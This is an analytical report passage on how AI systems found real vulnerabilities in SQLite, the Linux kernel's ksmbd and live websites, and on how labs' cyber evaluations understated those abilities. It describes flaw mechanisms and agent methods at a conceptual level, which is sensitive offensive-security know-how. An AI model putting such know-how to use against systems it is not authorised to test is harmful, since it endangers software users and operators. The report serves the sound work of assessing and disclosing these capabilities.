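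Bhatt and colleagues had written that solving such tests reliably would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". Two months later GPT-4 Turbo could solve one whole group of them, but Glazunov and Brand still described models' abilities as rather basic. The tests did not involve finding the right place to look, which the two researchers called a large part of security research. They thought language models had to improve substantially before such tools would make much difference to a researcher's daily work. It seems more likely that Meta had overestimated the difficulty of its buffer overflow tests than that a breakthrough had occurred.

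### The SQLite flaw

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and by early October 2024 it had found a vulnerability in real software. The target was SQLite, a free database engine that phones, browsers and many other programs use to store data. (A less serious SQLite flaw, which a team had found in a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave the researchers the idea.)

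The Big Sleep team began with variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to one already fixed. Google Project Zero explained that attackers kept exploiting variants of patched vulnerabilities and that fuzzing was failing to catch them. The team also thought the task suited a language model better than an open-ended search, because the earlier flaw gives the model a starting point and a specific idea to test.

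In the SQLite trial, the team applied this idea loosely. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the programmer's description and the altered lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems. The change that led to the discovery concerned how SQLite handles certain search conditions, and was only loosely related to the flaw.

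SQLite refers to the columns of a table by number and uses −1 as a special code for a row's built-in identifier. Any function that receives a column number therefore has to handle −1, but one function, in an extension that generates series of numbers, did not. It used the column number to calculate a position in a short list in memory, so −1 made it write before the start of the list and damage other data. This error is called a stack buffer underflow, and the stack is the memory where a program keeps the data of its running functions. In the team's tests, the damaged data included part of a memory address that the function was about to use, so an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw.

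After reading the change, the agent first suspected two other functions that deal with search conditions. It explored the code, then adapted and ran a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. The agent worked out the problem from the error message, searched the code for other extensions it could use, and picked the one for number series. Its new query reached one of the suspected functions and then the faulty one, and the program crashed.

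Until then the agent had been vague about what it was trying to trigger. The team compared its progress to that of a human researcher who looks for one bug and finds a slightly different one. The agent did much better once it had a crash to examine. It traced the cause to the special value −1 and wrote a one-line query aimed at that case. The program crashed again, and the agent wrote a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

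The flaw was easier to confirm because the team used a test version of SQLite with extra checks, one of which stops the program if the position in the list is out of range. The version for ordinary users omits that check, so the function would have overwritten memory without warning. The agent proved that the flaw existed, and the team worked out what the flaw could do in the ordinary version. They did not report building an exploit.

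SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the faulty code appeared in an official release. Their fix is good independent evidence that the flaw was real. The agent's efficiency is harder to judge because the team did not publish how many changes it tried, how many runs failed or how many false positives there were.

The team believed that nobody had publicly shown an AI agent finding a new "exploitable memory-safety issue" in widely used software before. The claim is narrow. The word "exploitable" distinguishes this flaw from the one in the DARPA contest, and the Illinois group's agent had already found a new web flaw in February 2024, although on a neglected site. ITPro reported that Google acknowledged AI tools had already discovered other types of vulnerability.

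### Why fuzzing had missed it

The query that crashed SQLite was so short that the team wondered why years of fuzzing had not found the flaw. Most of the explanation was in how the fuzzing had been set up and used. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, tested a copy of SQLite without the number-series extension. Another fuzzing set-up included the faulty function, but in an older version without the flaw. A third was suitable, but few people seem to have used it.

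The team then tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a popular fuzzer. They checked that the sample inputs contained the two key terms in the crashing query, but AFL did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. AFL alters its samples at random and chooses what to try next based on which parts of the program each one reaches. This was little help here because a query could reach the faulty function without triggering the flaw. The team concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started with a sample very close to the crashing query.

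This does not show that Big Sleep was better than fuzzing in general, because AFL is poorly suited to database queries. Most random changes make a query invalid, and SQLite rejects it immediately. The team called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well.

### How far Project Zero was an outsider

Google makes Gemini and employs Project Zero's researchers, and Google DeepMind staff worked on Big Sleep. The team may have had help and computing power unavailable to ordinary customers. But it was looking for bugs, not deciding whether Gemini was safe to release, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was already on the market. The SQLite discovery is therefore best treated as a result from inside the company but outside its release assessment. The GPT-4 Turbo work is easier to classify as outside research, because Glazunov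 and Brand had no part in OpenAI's decisions. They still got far more from the model than Meta had.

Google DeepMind's own cyber tests from the first half of 2024 mostly covered the previous generation, Gemini 1.0. A revised version of Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes them. DeepMind gave the models capture-the-flag challenges and a command line. The largest model, Ultra, solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. DeepMind also tested whether the models could recognize vulnerabilities in the source code of single functions and tell which code changes were security patches. Their accuracy on both tasks was "notably low".

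DeepMind published fuller results in March 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 challenges from InterCode-CTF, a public set at high-school level. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that this put the Ultra version only slightly ahead of Lemur-70B-Chat, an open-weight model from Salesforce.

The SQLite discovery is consistent with these results. It came from a newer model, and the task favoured Big Sleep. Every wrong answer lowers a model's accuracy when it has to judge whether functions are flawed, but Big Sleep's agent can try something else if a guess fails to crash the program. DeepMind's test also used single functions, while the SQLite flaw depended on the meaning of −1, which is defined elsewhere in the code.

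DeepMind's finding about exploration and planning is harder to reconcile with the SQLite run, in which the agent recovered from a failed test and found another approach. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have been better at exploring and planning than Gemini 1.0, or Big Sleep's tools may have made the difference, but the published results do not show which.

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, did better on InterCode-CTF in December 2024. Their best agent used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and solved 81 of 85 challenges with five attempts at each. This can't be compared directly with DeepMind's 24 of 81, because both the models and the scaffold were different. But Palisade also tested GPT-4o alone in different scaffolds. On the first attempt, it solved 30% of the challenges in a basic agent and 83% with better tools, a full record of its actions and a written thought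 before each action.

Some of the challenges may have been in OpenAI's training data. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, though seven of those seemed easy anyway. But memorization could explain the jump from 30% to 83% only if the new scaffold also made GPT-4o better at recalling answers. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-4o solved 19% of its high-school challenges with ten attempts at each. The two sets of challenges may differ in difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that OpenAI's test did not measure the model's full ability.

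DeepMind still reported modest skills in a Gemini model after the SQLite discovery. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs. It solved 11, including 4 of the 8 easy ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that current models mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. Google's credits for Big Sleep include none of the paper's eight authors.

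### Big Sleep in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Google announced the discovery of another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) described it as critical and known only to attackers, who were likely to use it soon. SQLite's maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said that an attacker able to insert database commands might cause an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. SQLite could then read past the end of a list in memory.

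Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called it "the first time an AI agent has been used to directly foil efforts" by attackers to use a vulnerability. It is unclear how much the agent contributed. Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, had supplied information, but SecurityWeek could not establish what Big Sleep had been told because Google refused to give technical details. If the group had pointed the agent to a particular part of SQLite, the agent's task would have been much easier than in 2024. According to Google Cloud, the attackers had found the flaw before Big Sleep did.

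*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its next generation of models, describes a significant increase in how much Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with cyberattacks. The model did not reach any of DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels in safety assessments, but DeepMind began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards for the first cyber level.

In August 2025, Google's vice president of security, Heather Adkins, announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found and Google had reported. Most were in open-source software, including the image editor ImageMagick and the audio and video library FFmpeg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. Google lists the publicly disclosed ones on an issue tracker.

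In 2025, Big Sleep also found bugs in Chrome's graphics software and in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Big Sleep had become part of Chrome's routine checks by July 2026. Every 24 hours, it and another tool, CodeMender, examine changes to the browser's code. In May 2026, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical.

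Google also fixed 1,072 security bugs in two recent versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, but that total includes bugs from every source. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a separate Gemini agent, which found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Google still uses fuzzing alongside these agents and considers it especially effective at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

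## Spring 2025: o3 finds a flaw in the Linux kernel

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini were the first models the company launched under its rewritten Preparedness Framework. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. In the system card, dated 16 April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 89% of the high-school hacking challenges, 68% of the college-level ones and 59% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o could solve hardly any challenges above high-school level. OpenAI changed the set of challenges in between, but that is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

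o3 did less well on the other tests. It could not complete either of OpenAI's two cyber ranges by itself or with a rough plan of the attack. It succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. On challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities was 29%, below o4-mini's 34%. The firm saw some good planning, such as compiling a target's source code to get a copy to practise on, but the models sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. It concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as an offensive tool.

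OpenAI said it placed o3 below the High threshold because the model had not done well enough on the professional challenges and could not solve a cyber range without solution code. The company did not publish what score would have been good enough. It also cautioned that the challenge results "likely represent lower bounds" on the model's ability, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Later tests by AISI support that caution. On the institute's own cyber ranges, giving models ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

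None of the tests OpenAI described involved searching a large, real program for unknown flaws. About five weeks later, security researcher Sean Heelan published the result of such a search.

### A test with a known answer

Heelan had been looking for vulnerabilities in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel that lets other computers read and write files over a network using the SMB protocol. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine. Heelan had started this work as a break from building tools with language models, but when o3 came out he used the flaws he had found as a quick benchmark. Heelan (2025) explained what he did in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, and published his prompts.

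Heelan used o3 through its programming interface without giving it any tools, so it could not run code or search the web. It therefore could not have looked up the answer, whereas Rohlf's main objection to the Illinois group's study of known vulnerabilities was that the model could have done so. o3 is also unlikely to have remembered the first flaw from its training data. Heelan's patch for it, *ksmbd* (2025), is dated 7 April, nine days before the o3 system card, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37778 kernel* (2025) shows that the flaw reached that company's public tracker on 1 May.

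That first flaw, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free, meaning that a program frees a piece of memory and keeps using it, even though the kernel may have since given that memory to something else. ksmbd keeps a record of the user for each client session. In one kind of login, it frees the old record and relies on another function to replace it. That function can return without doing so, which leaves the session pointing at freed memory.

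To find the flaw, a model has to work out how a session can reach the state in which ksmbd frees the record, that the second function doesn't always replace it, and that code elsewhere may still use it. Heelan considered this far from trivial but not terribly complicated, and he could have explained the whole path to a colleague in ten minutes.

He wanted to imitate an automated system, so he chose the code by a rule that software could follow. He took the function that handles a "session setup" request, the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. He then added the code that receives requests and opens and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. But he chose a depth of three because it was just enough to include everything relevant to the flaw. An automated search for an unknown flaw would have had to use a guessed depth,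 which might have left out necessary code or included a lot of unnecessary code.

Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws and gave it a short description of ksmbd, its design and the attacks it needed to withstand. He also urged the model to report nothing rather than a false positive. He had not tested whether this instruction helped, and compared his prompt to "saying a prayer".

Heelan ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no flaw, and Heelan counted another 28 reports as false positives. These numbers add up to 102, perhaps because a couple of runs produced more than one report or because he miscounted, but the difference is too small to matter. About 22% of the reports of a flaw were right.

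Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan called o3's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the evidence for that is weak. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would split their 11 successes at least this unevenly about one time in five. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is harder to attribute to chance. Sonnet 3.7 may also have been at a disadvantage. Its reports read like a work log, and one commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*, suspected that Heelan had not turned on the model's separate thinking mode.

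### The flaw that Heelan had missed

Heelan next gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's request handlers at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. If this worked, a tool could feed o3 whole files. With this much code, o3 found the login flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. This flaw is now CVE-2025-37899. Willison, in his note on *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, also put o3's success rate for it at 1 in 100.

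SMB lets a client open a second connection and attach it to an existing session. ksmbd can handle requests from the two connections at the same time, in separate threads. Suppose one thread is using the user record while writing a file for the second connection, and the client logs off on the first. The thread handling the logoff waits for other requests on its own connection to finish, but not for requests on the second connection, so it frees the user record while the other thread is still using it.

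The flaw is hard to see from the logoff code alone, which waits, frees the user record and then clears the pointer, the stored address that other code uses to find the record. A reader also has to know that two connections can share a session, that the wait covers only one of them, and that many other functions use the record directly. The session has a counter of the threads using it, so that ksmbd won't free it too early, but the user record has no counter of its own. o3's report included all of these points.

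A reader also has to consider the order in which the threads' steps run. Each thread can behave correctly alone, and the error appears only when their steps overlap in a particular way. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, too many to check by hand. The reader instead has to work out which objects the threads share and what prevents one thread from freeing an object that the other needs. Big Sleep's SQLite flaw required no such timing, and a short database query was enough to crash the test version of the program. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a concurrency flaw of this kind before.

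The kernel's maintainers accepted that the flaw was real. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) describes the same situation, in which ksmbd frees the record while handling one connection and another connection is still using it. Heelan wrote the fix. A version for an older kernel, Kalashnikov and Heelan's patch for ksmbd, only deletes four lines.

o3's report also revealed a mistake in Heelan's own work. For the login flaw, he had proposed clearing the pointer immediately after freeing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record in the brief moment between the two steps. Heelan had exploited shared sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd flaw, but he hadn't thought of them when he wrote this fix. Heelan's second patch for ksmbd explains the gap, which received a catalogue number of its own, as recorded in NVD's *CVE-2025-37924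 Detail*.

He then went back to o3's reports on the login flaw. In some, the model had suggested the same inadequate fix, but in others it had noted that clearing the pointer would not be enough because of shared sessions. Heelan concluded that "in theory" he would have done a better job with o3 than without it, but there were so many false positives that he might not have read each report closely enough to notice the problem with the fix.

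The severity of the new flaw is less clear. o3's report said that, depending on the timing, an attacker might run code inside the kernel or the machine might crash. Heelan did not publish an exploit that would settle the matter. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899 kernel* (2025) rates the flaw as low severity. Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives it a preliminary score of 4.7 out of 10, on the assumption that an attack would be difficult and could only disrupt the machine. BellSoft's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives it 7.8, on the assumption that an attack would be easy and could expose or alter data. Both scores are also based on an attack from an account on the machine itself, although Heelan described the flaw as remote and ksmbd answers requests from a network.

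### How many runs, and how many reports to read

A success rate of 1% or 8% sounds poor, but software can repeat a request as often as its owner is willing to pay for. By the formula for repeated attempts, a model with a success rate of p per run needs this many runs for a 90% chance of at least one success:

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

A 90% chance of finding a flaw takes 28 runs at a success rate of 8% per run, and about 230 at 1%. Heelan's 100 runs with the larger package would miss a flaw with a 1% success rate 37% of the time, so he was somewhat lucky to see the new one. The same code could have contained other flaws of similar difficulty that o3 would have reported in a second batch.

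The figure of 230 is very uncertain because it depends on a single success. One success in 100 runs is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%, so reaching a 90% chance of at least one success could take around 40 runs or around 9,000.

o3 read far fewer tokens for each time it found the login flaw when it was given a smaller package of code. At 27,000 tokens a run and an 8% success rate, it read about 340,000 tokens for each success. With the larger package it read about 10 million, some 30 times as many. Dividing the code into small packages would therefore use fewer tokens unless it took more than about 30 of them to cover everything. However, this could hide a flaw that depends on code in different packages. For example, the code that attaches a second connection to a session belongs to session setup, so a package built around the logoff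 function might have left it out.

Reading the reports was a bigger burden than the computing time. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, but didn't explain how he arrived at this. It doesn't fit the smaller test, which produced only three or four false positives for each correct report. It does fit the larger test if he counted two useful results, one for each flaw, in 100 runs. But some of those runs may have reported no flaw, in which case there was less to read than the ratio suggests.

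If an expert needed ten minutes to check each report, checking one from each of the 230 runs would take 38 hours. It would take about 11 hours if o3 gave false positives as often as in the smaller test. Either might be a reasonable amount of time for an expert to spend finding a serious kernel vulnerability, but volunteer maintainers would be spending their time poorly if they had to check unvetted reports from strangers.

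### What the human contributed

One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Heelan knew the code extremely well, so he was well placed to separate the real flaw from the noise. Others worried about people who couldn't do this and were already flooding open-source projects with worthless AI-written reports. Another commenter asked who used ksmbd, since most Linux machines that share files this way run Samba, an older program outside the kernel.

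Besides reading the reports, Heelan chose a part of the kernel in which he had already found several flaws, selected the code, explained its design to o3 and specified the class of flaw. Specifying the class was a large hint, because it directed o3 to concentrate on where the code frees memory and what might still be using that memory. The logoff flaw also involved the same user record as the login flaw. Ryan, a commenter on Heelan's post, was not surprised that a model would find a flaw so similar to the benchmark.

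Ryan objected more broadly that language models only predict sequences of characters and do not reason about code or understand it. He feared that security teams would hand over their analysis to software that couldn't really do it. Heelan replied that "comprehend" could be replaced with "solve", a word he would also use for a fuzzer that managed the same task. He thought of a model as something like a fuzzer, from which one draws many samples. In his view, it doesn't matter if 99% of the answers are nonsense as long as there is a reliable way to verify them.

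That answers the philosophical point, but Heelan's experiment had no automatic way to verify o3's claims. Big Sleep's agent could run SQLite and see it crash, whereas o3 could only predict what would happen. Another Hacker News commenter suggested letting an agent send requests to an unmodified copy of ksmbd while using a kernel memory checker to detect errors. This would remove most false positives, but it could miss real flaws like this one, which cause an error only if a request arrives at the right moment.

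The hints make the experiment weaker evidence that o3 could search a program unaided, but they don't explain away the result. Heelan had the same hints, plus years of experience and the knowledge that sessions could be shared, and he had missed the flaw. o3 also received no description of the login flaw in its prompt, so it could not have been copying from an example there. In terms of the four tasks called "finding vulnerabilities", it had gone beyond spotting a flaw in a function that someone had selected, but it had searched only one component of an enormous program. It had neither proved that the flaw was real nor written an exploit. (Heelan took up exploit-writing in 2026.)

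Heelan concluded that o3 made expert vulnerability researchers considerably more effective, but that "the machines aren't about to replace you". He thought earlier models had never quite lived up to expectations on real problems, and that o3 was the first with a high enough chance of a correct answer to justify the effort of trying. He also wrote that o3 had a reasonable chance of solving, or helping to solve, any problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. His own results support that claim only for someone prepared to run the model many times and read the output.

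He also expected the ratio of good reports to bad ones to improve. Kernel research with AI moved quickly after that. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found a kernel flaw with the company's AI code analyser and reported it in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. OpenAI searched the kernel with its own models later that year.

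### Which of OpenAI's statements the finding affects

Heelan's result does not affect OpenAI's scores, because he did not run any of the hacking challenges or cyber ranges, and a model can be good at reading code yet bad at finding its way through a network. If anything, his result supports the warning that the scores were lower bounds, though not quite in the way OpenAI expected. OpenAI thought better scaffolds and elicitation would bring out more of o3's ability, but Heelan used no scaffold. He gave o3 a different task and repeated it 100 times.

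The finding has more bearing on Pattern Labs' conclusion, which OpenAI published, that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Heelan's experience doesn't contradict that conclusion, because he is an expert, but the conclusion didn't cover experts, the people o3 could help most. Readers of the system card would not have learned that o3 could find a kernel flaw that a specialist had overlooked and a mistake in his own fix.

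The conclusion held up fairly well for less skilled users. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organization RAND ran a randomized trial with 157 people, described in its *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half could use AI tools, and o3 was among the models tested. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and access to it did not significantly improve their results, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. RAND later gave the same challenges to an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and the agent solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

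OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High also still holds. Heelan's experiment automated no exploitation and only part of vulnerability discovery, because he still had to choose the code and pick out the true report. OpenAI explained High in *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) partly as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems. o3 had found a zero-day vulnerability in a network service, but nobody had shown that it could build an exploit for it.

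OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* announced a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software and disclosed that the company's systems had already found zero-days. YesWeHack's *OpenAI VDP for bugs found by AI, CVE funding fears persist* (2025) covered the announcement on 30 June. The o3 system card, published less than eleven weeks earlier, had not mentioned any such discoveries. OpenAI's systems may have made them before o3's release, in which case the company knew more about their ability to find real flaws than it told the public, or afterwards, in which case it was learning about that ability at about the same time as Heelan.

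## August 2025: GPT-5 performs far better in a security firm's agent than in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and said it was about as good at hacking as o3. Eight days later XBOW, a company that sells automated security tests of websites, reported that its hacking agent performed much better with GPT-5. XBOW's results are easier to compare with OpenAI's than Heelan's o3 results were, because XBOW used tasks that resemble some of OpenAI's own, while Heelan used a kind of task that OpenAI left out.

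### What OpenAI and Pattern Labs found

OpenAI tested the cyber skills of two models in the GPT-5 family, the main reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports pass@12 on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. Neither model improved on its predecessors, and o3 still had the best score on the professional challenges.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) later put GPT-5's score on such challenges at 27%. OpenAI had changed the test in July, so this score is not directly comparable with the 59% that o3 had scored on professional challenges in April. OpenAI added newer challenges and dropped trivial ones, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025).

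OpenAI also expanded its cyber ranges from two scenarios to five, four "light" and one "medium". In 30 unaided attempts at each, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five. Given a rough plan of the attack, it occasionally solved two of the light ones.

The smaller model did better than gpt-5-thinking. It solved one light scenario twice without the plan, and with the plan it became the first model to break into the simulated online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking usually stopped sooner. If so, the larger model's scores reflected its persistence as much as its skill, and a scaffold that kept it working might have raised them.

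OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5 model reached the High threshold, and again warned that its results were probably lower bounds.

Pattern Labs gave gpt-5-thinking several attempts at each of its challenges, with 50 turns per attempt. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities was 35%, compared with 29% for o3 in April. The firm concluded that GPT-5 had better offensive skills than o3, a more favourable conclusion than OpenAI drew from its own tests.

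In one challenge that o3 had failed, a computer regularly read its network settings from a shared drive, contacted a server and sent whatever files the server requested. Nobody told the model about this routine, so it had to reconstruct it from log files. It then changed the settings to direct the computer to a false server and requested the file containing the flag. Each step is fairly ordinary, but the model had to work out that the computer would send the flag to whichever server its settings specified.

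The firm, now called Irregular, wrote that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, because it doubted the approach would work or turned to simpler ideas. The firm considered the model smarter than earlier ones but not a dependable offensive tool. In the system card, the firm concluded that GPT-5, like o3, would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and did not "enable the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". That wording closely follows one of the two ways a model can qualify as High under OpenAI's criteria.

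### XBOW before GPT-5

XBOW was already well known because its agent had reached the top of the US ranking in June 2025 on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. These results came from older models, so they aren't evidence of GPT-5's abilities, but they show that XBOW had a working system in which to run GPT-5.

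XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives figures for nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports, mostly without fixing the flaws. Another 208 reports were duplicates of earlier ones, 209 were classed as "informative" and 36 did not apply. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. XBOW wrote that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. One of the better finds was a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, which affected more than 2,000 machines.

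People chose the agent's targets, and XBOW's security team reviewed its reports before sending them, as HackerOne requires for automated tools, although XBOW described the agent as needing no human input. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* also reported that the agent cost more to run than it earned. In August HackerOne began ranking individuals separately from companies and other groups, a change it explained in *Hacking in the Age of AI*.

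A central coordinator in XBOW's system tracks what the agents have learned about a website and decides what to examine next. It sends agents that specialize in different kinds of flaw and have tools designed for language models, because ordinary hacking software is awkward for models to use. Separate checking programs then test each reported flaw. For a cross-site scripting report, for example, a browser visits the site to check whether the planted script runs.

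A "solver" agent does much of the work. It receives one part of a website and one type of flaw to look for, and has to demonstrate the flaw. According to XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys*, the solver normally gets 80 steps, after which starting over is more efficient than continuing with an agent that has accumulated false assumptions. XBOW's benchmark consists of tasks of this kind, built mostly from open-source projects and packaged like capture-the-flag challenges.

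Before August, the solver got its best results from what XBOW calls an alloy. At each step the software chose at random between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it presented the other model's messages to the chosen model as its own. The alloy solved 55% of the benchmark, more than either model solved alone.

### The same agent with GPT-5

de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that replacing the alloy with GPT-5 raised the benchmark score from 55% to 79%. That is a large gain, though not a doubling. Two separate attempts by the alloy had together solved 68.8% in XBOW's earlier experiments, so if the tasks were the same, one attempt with GPT-5 was worth more than two with the alloy.

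The doubling refers to real websites. XBOW demonstrated its agent on live HackerOne targets at Black Hat, a security conference, and repeated the run with GPT-5 a week later. The agent then broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time, although both runs were very short compared with a full security test. XBOW (2026) later wrote that GPT-5 had more than doubled performance on benchmarks too, which doesn't match its earlier published figures of 55% and 79%.

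Another comparison looked at which flaws each version found. In a single run, the agent with GPT-5 found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the alloy had found. In the other direction, the alloy found only 23% of GPT-5's. Suppose both lists came from one run each and the alloy's list had 100 flaws on it. GPT-5 would have found 70 of them, and if those 70 were 23% of its own list, that list had

70 / 0.23 ≈ 304

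flaws on it, three times as many. If XBOW compiled the lists from several runs, this calculation doesn't work, and the percentages are better read as each version's chance of finding again, in one run, what the other had found. GPT-5 was far ahead on either reading. It still missed 30% of the alloy's flaws, perhaps only by chance.

The median successful exploit took 17 steps with GPT-5 and 24 with the alloy. De Moor and Ziegler took this as a sign of efficiency, but they also noted that GPT-5 wrote unusually long sequences of commands, which explored a site and carried out the next part of an attack in a single step. GPT-5 may therefore have needed fewer steps partly because it did more in each one.

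For flaws that let an attacker read a site's files, 18% of the alloy's reports were false positives, while GPT-5 had no false positives and almost twice as many findings. The results for cross-site scripting were less clear, because XBOW's checking software sometimes accepted incorrect reports from GPT-5. XBOW relied on that software to recognize successes, so a few of GPT-5's apparent successes elsewhere could also have been false.

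### The model's share and the agent's

XBOW has an interest in these results because it sells the agent, and nobody outside the company can rerun its private benchmark. But it could have promoted its agent with any model, and it had little reason to prefer OpenAI's. Any tuning it had done was presumably for the older models, which would have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage.

De Moor and Ziegler kept the agent the same and changed the model, so the rise from 55% to 79% measures how much better GPT-5 was than the alloy inside that agent. It does not establish their claim that the platform had brought out skills that GPT-5 did not display by itself. To measure what the agent contributed, they would have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark in a plain scaffold. They relied instead on OpenAI's results for GPT-5 "in isolation", but OpenAI had used different tasks and had given the model hacking tools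 and a simple scaffold.

The comparison with OpenAI's assessment is also indirect because OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with o3, not with Claude and Gemini. De Moor and Ziegler gave no score for o3, but said they "didn't get much joy" out of it. Early reasoning models had made XBOW's agent worse. One agent running DeepSeek's R1 reasoned for many minutes before sending the website a single request, concluded that a flaw existed, and wrote an elaborate exploit that got every address on the site wrong. GPT-5 was better at gathering information before settling on a theory.

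If o3 did no better than the alloy, GPT-5 was well ahead of o3 at this kind of work, rather than comparable to it as OpenAI had said. The alloy was also a fairly strong baseline. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, read XBOW's progress chart as showing Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's newest model, at just under 60%. That reading is rough, since Kellogg put GPT-5 at about 85%.

The results differ partly because the tasks did. XBOW tested only web flaws and told the solver where to look and what to look for. Web flaws were one category among several in OpenAI's challenges, and OpenAI's cyber ranges required a complete attack. A model could therefore improve greatly at XBOW's tasks without improving much on OpenAI's average. Pattern Labs' limit of 50 turns is a less likely explanation, because half of XBOW's successful exploits took 17 steps or fewer.

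De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment, but that the help GPT-5 needed could come from software instead of a person. Even so, they thought the model must have more general expertise in security than OpenAI's tests had brought out.

Pattern Labs' statement about "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities is harder to reconcile with XBOW's results. XBOW's agent, running GPT-5, was finding and exploiting flaws in companies' live websites, which most people would call operationally relevant. But in November OpenAI wrote that web application flaws had limited operational relevance compared with flaws in operating systems and their kernels. Under this narrower definition, XBOW's results don't overturn the "below High" verdict, though readers of the August system card could not have known how much the verdict depended on the definition.

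### Independent tests of GPT-5

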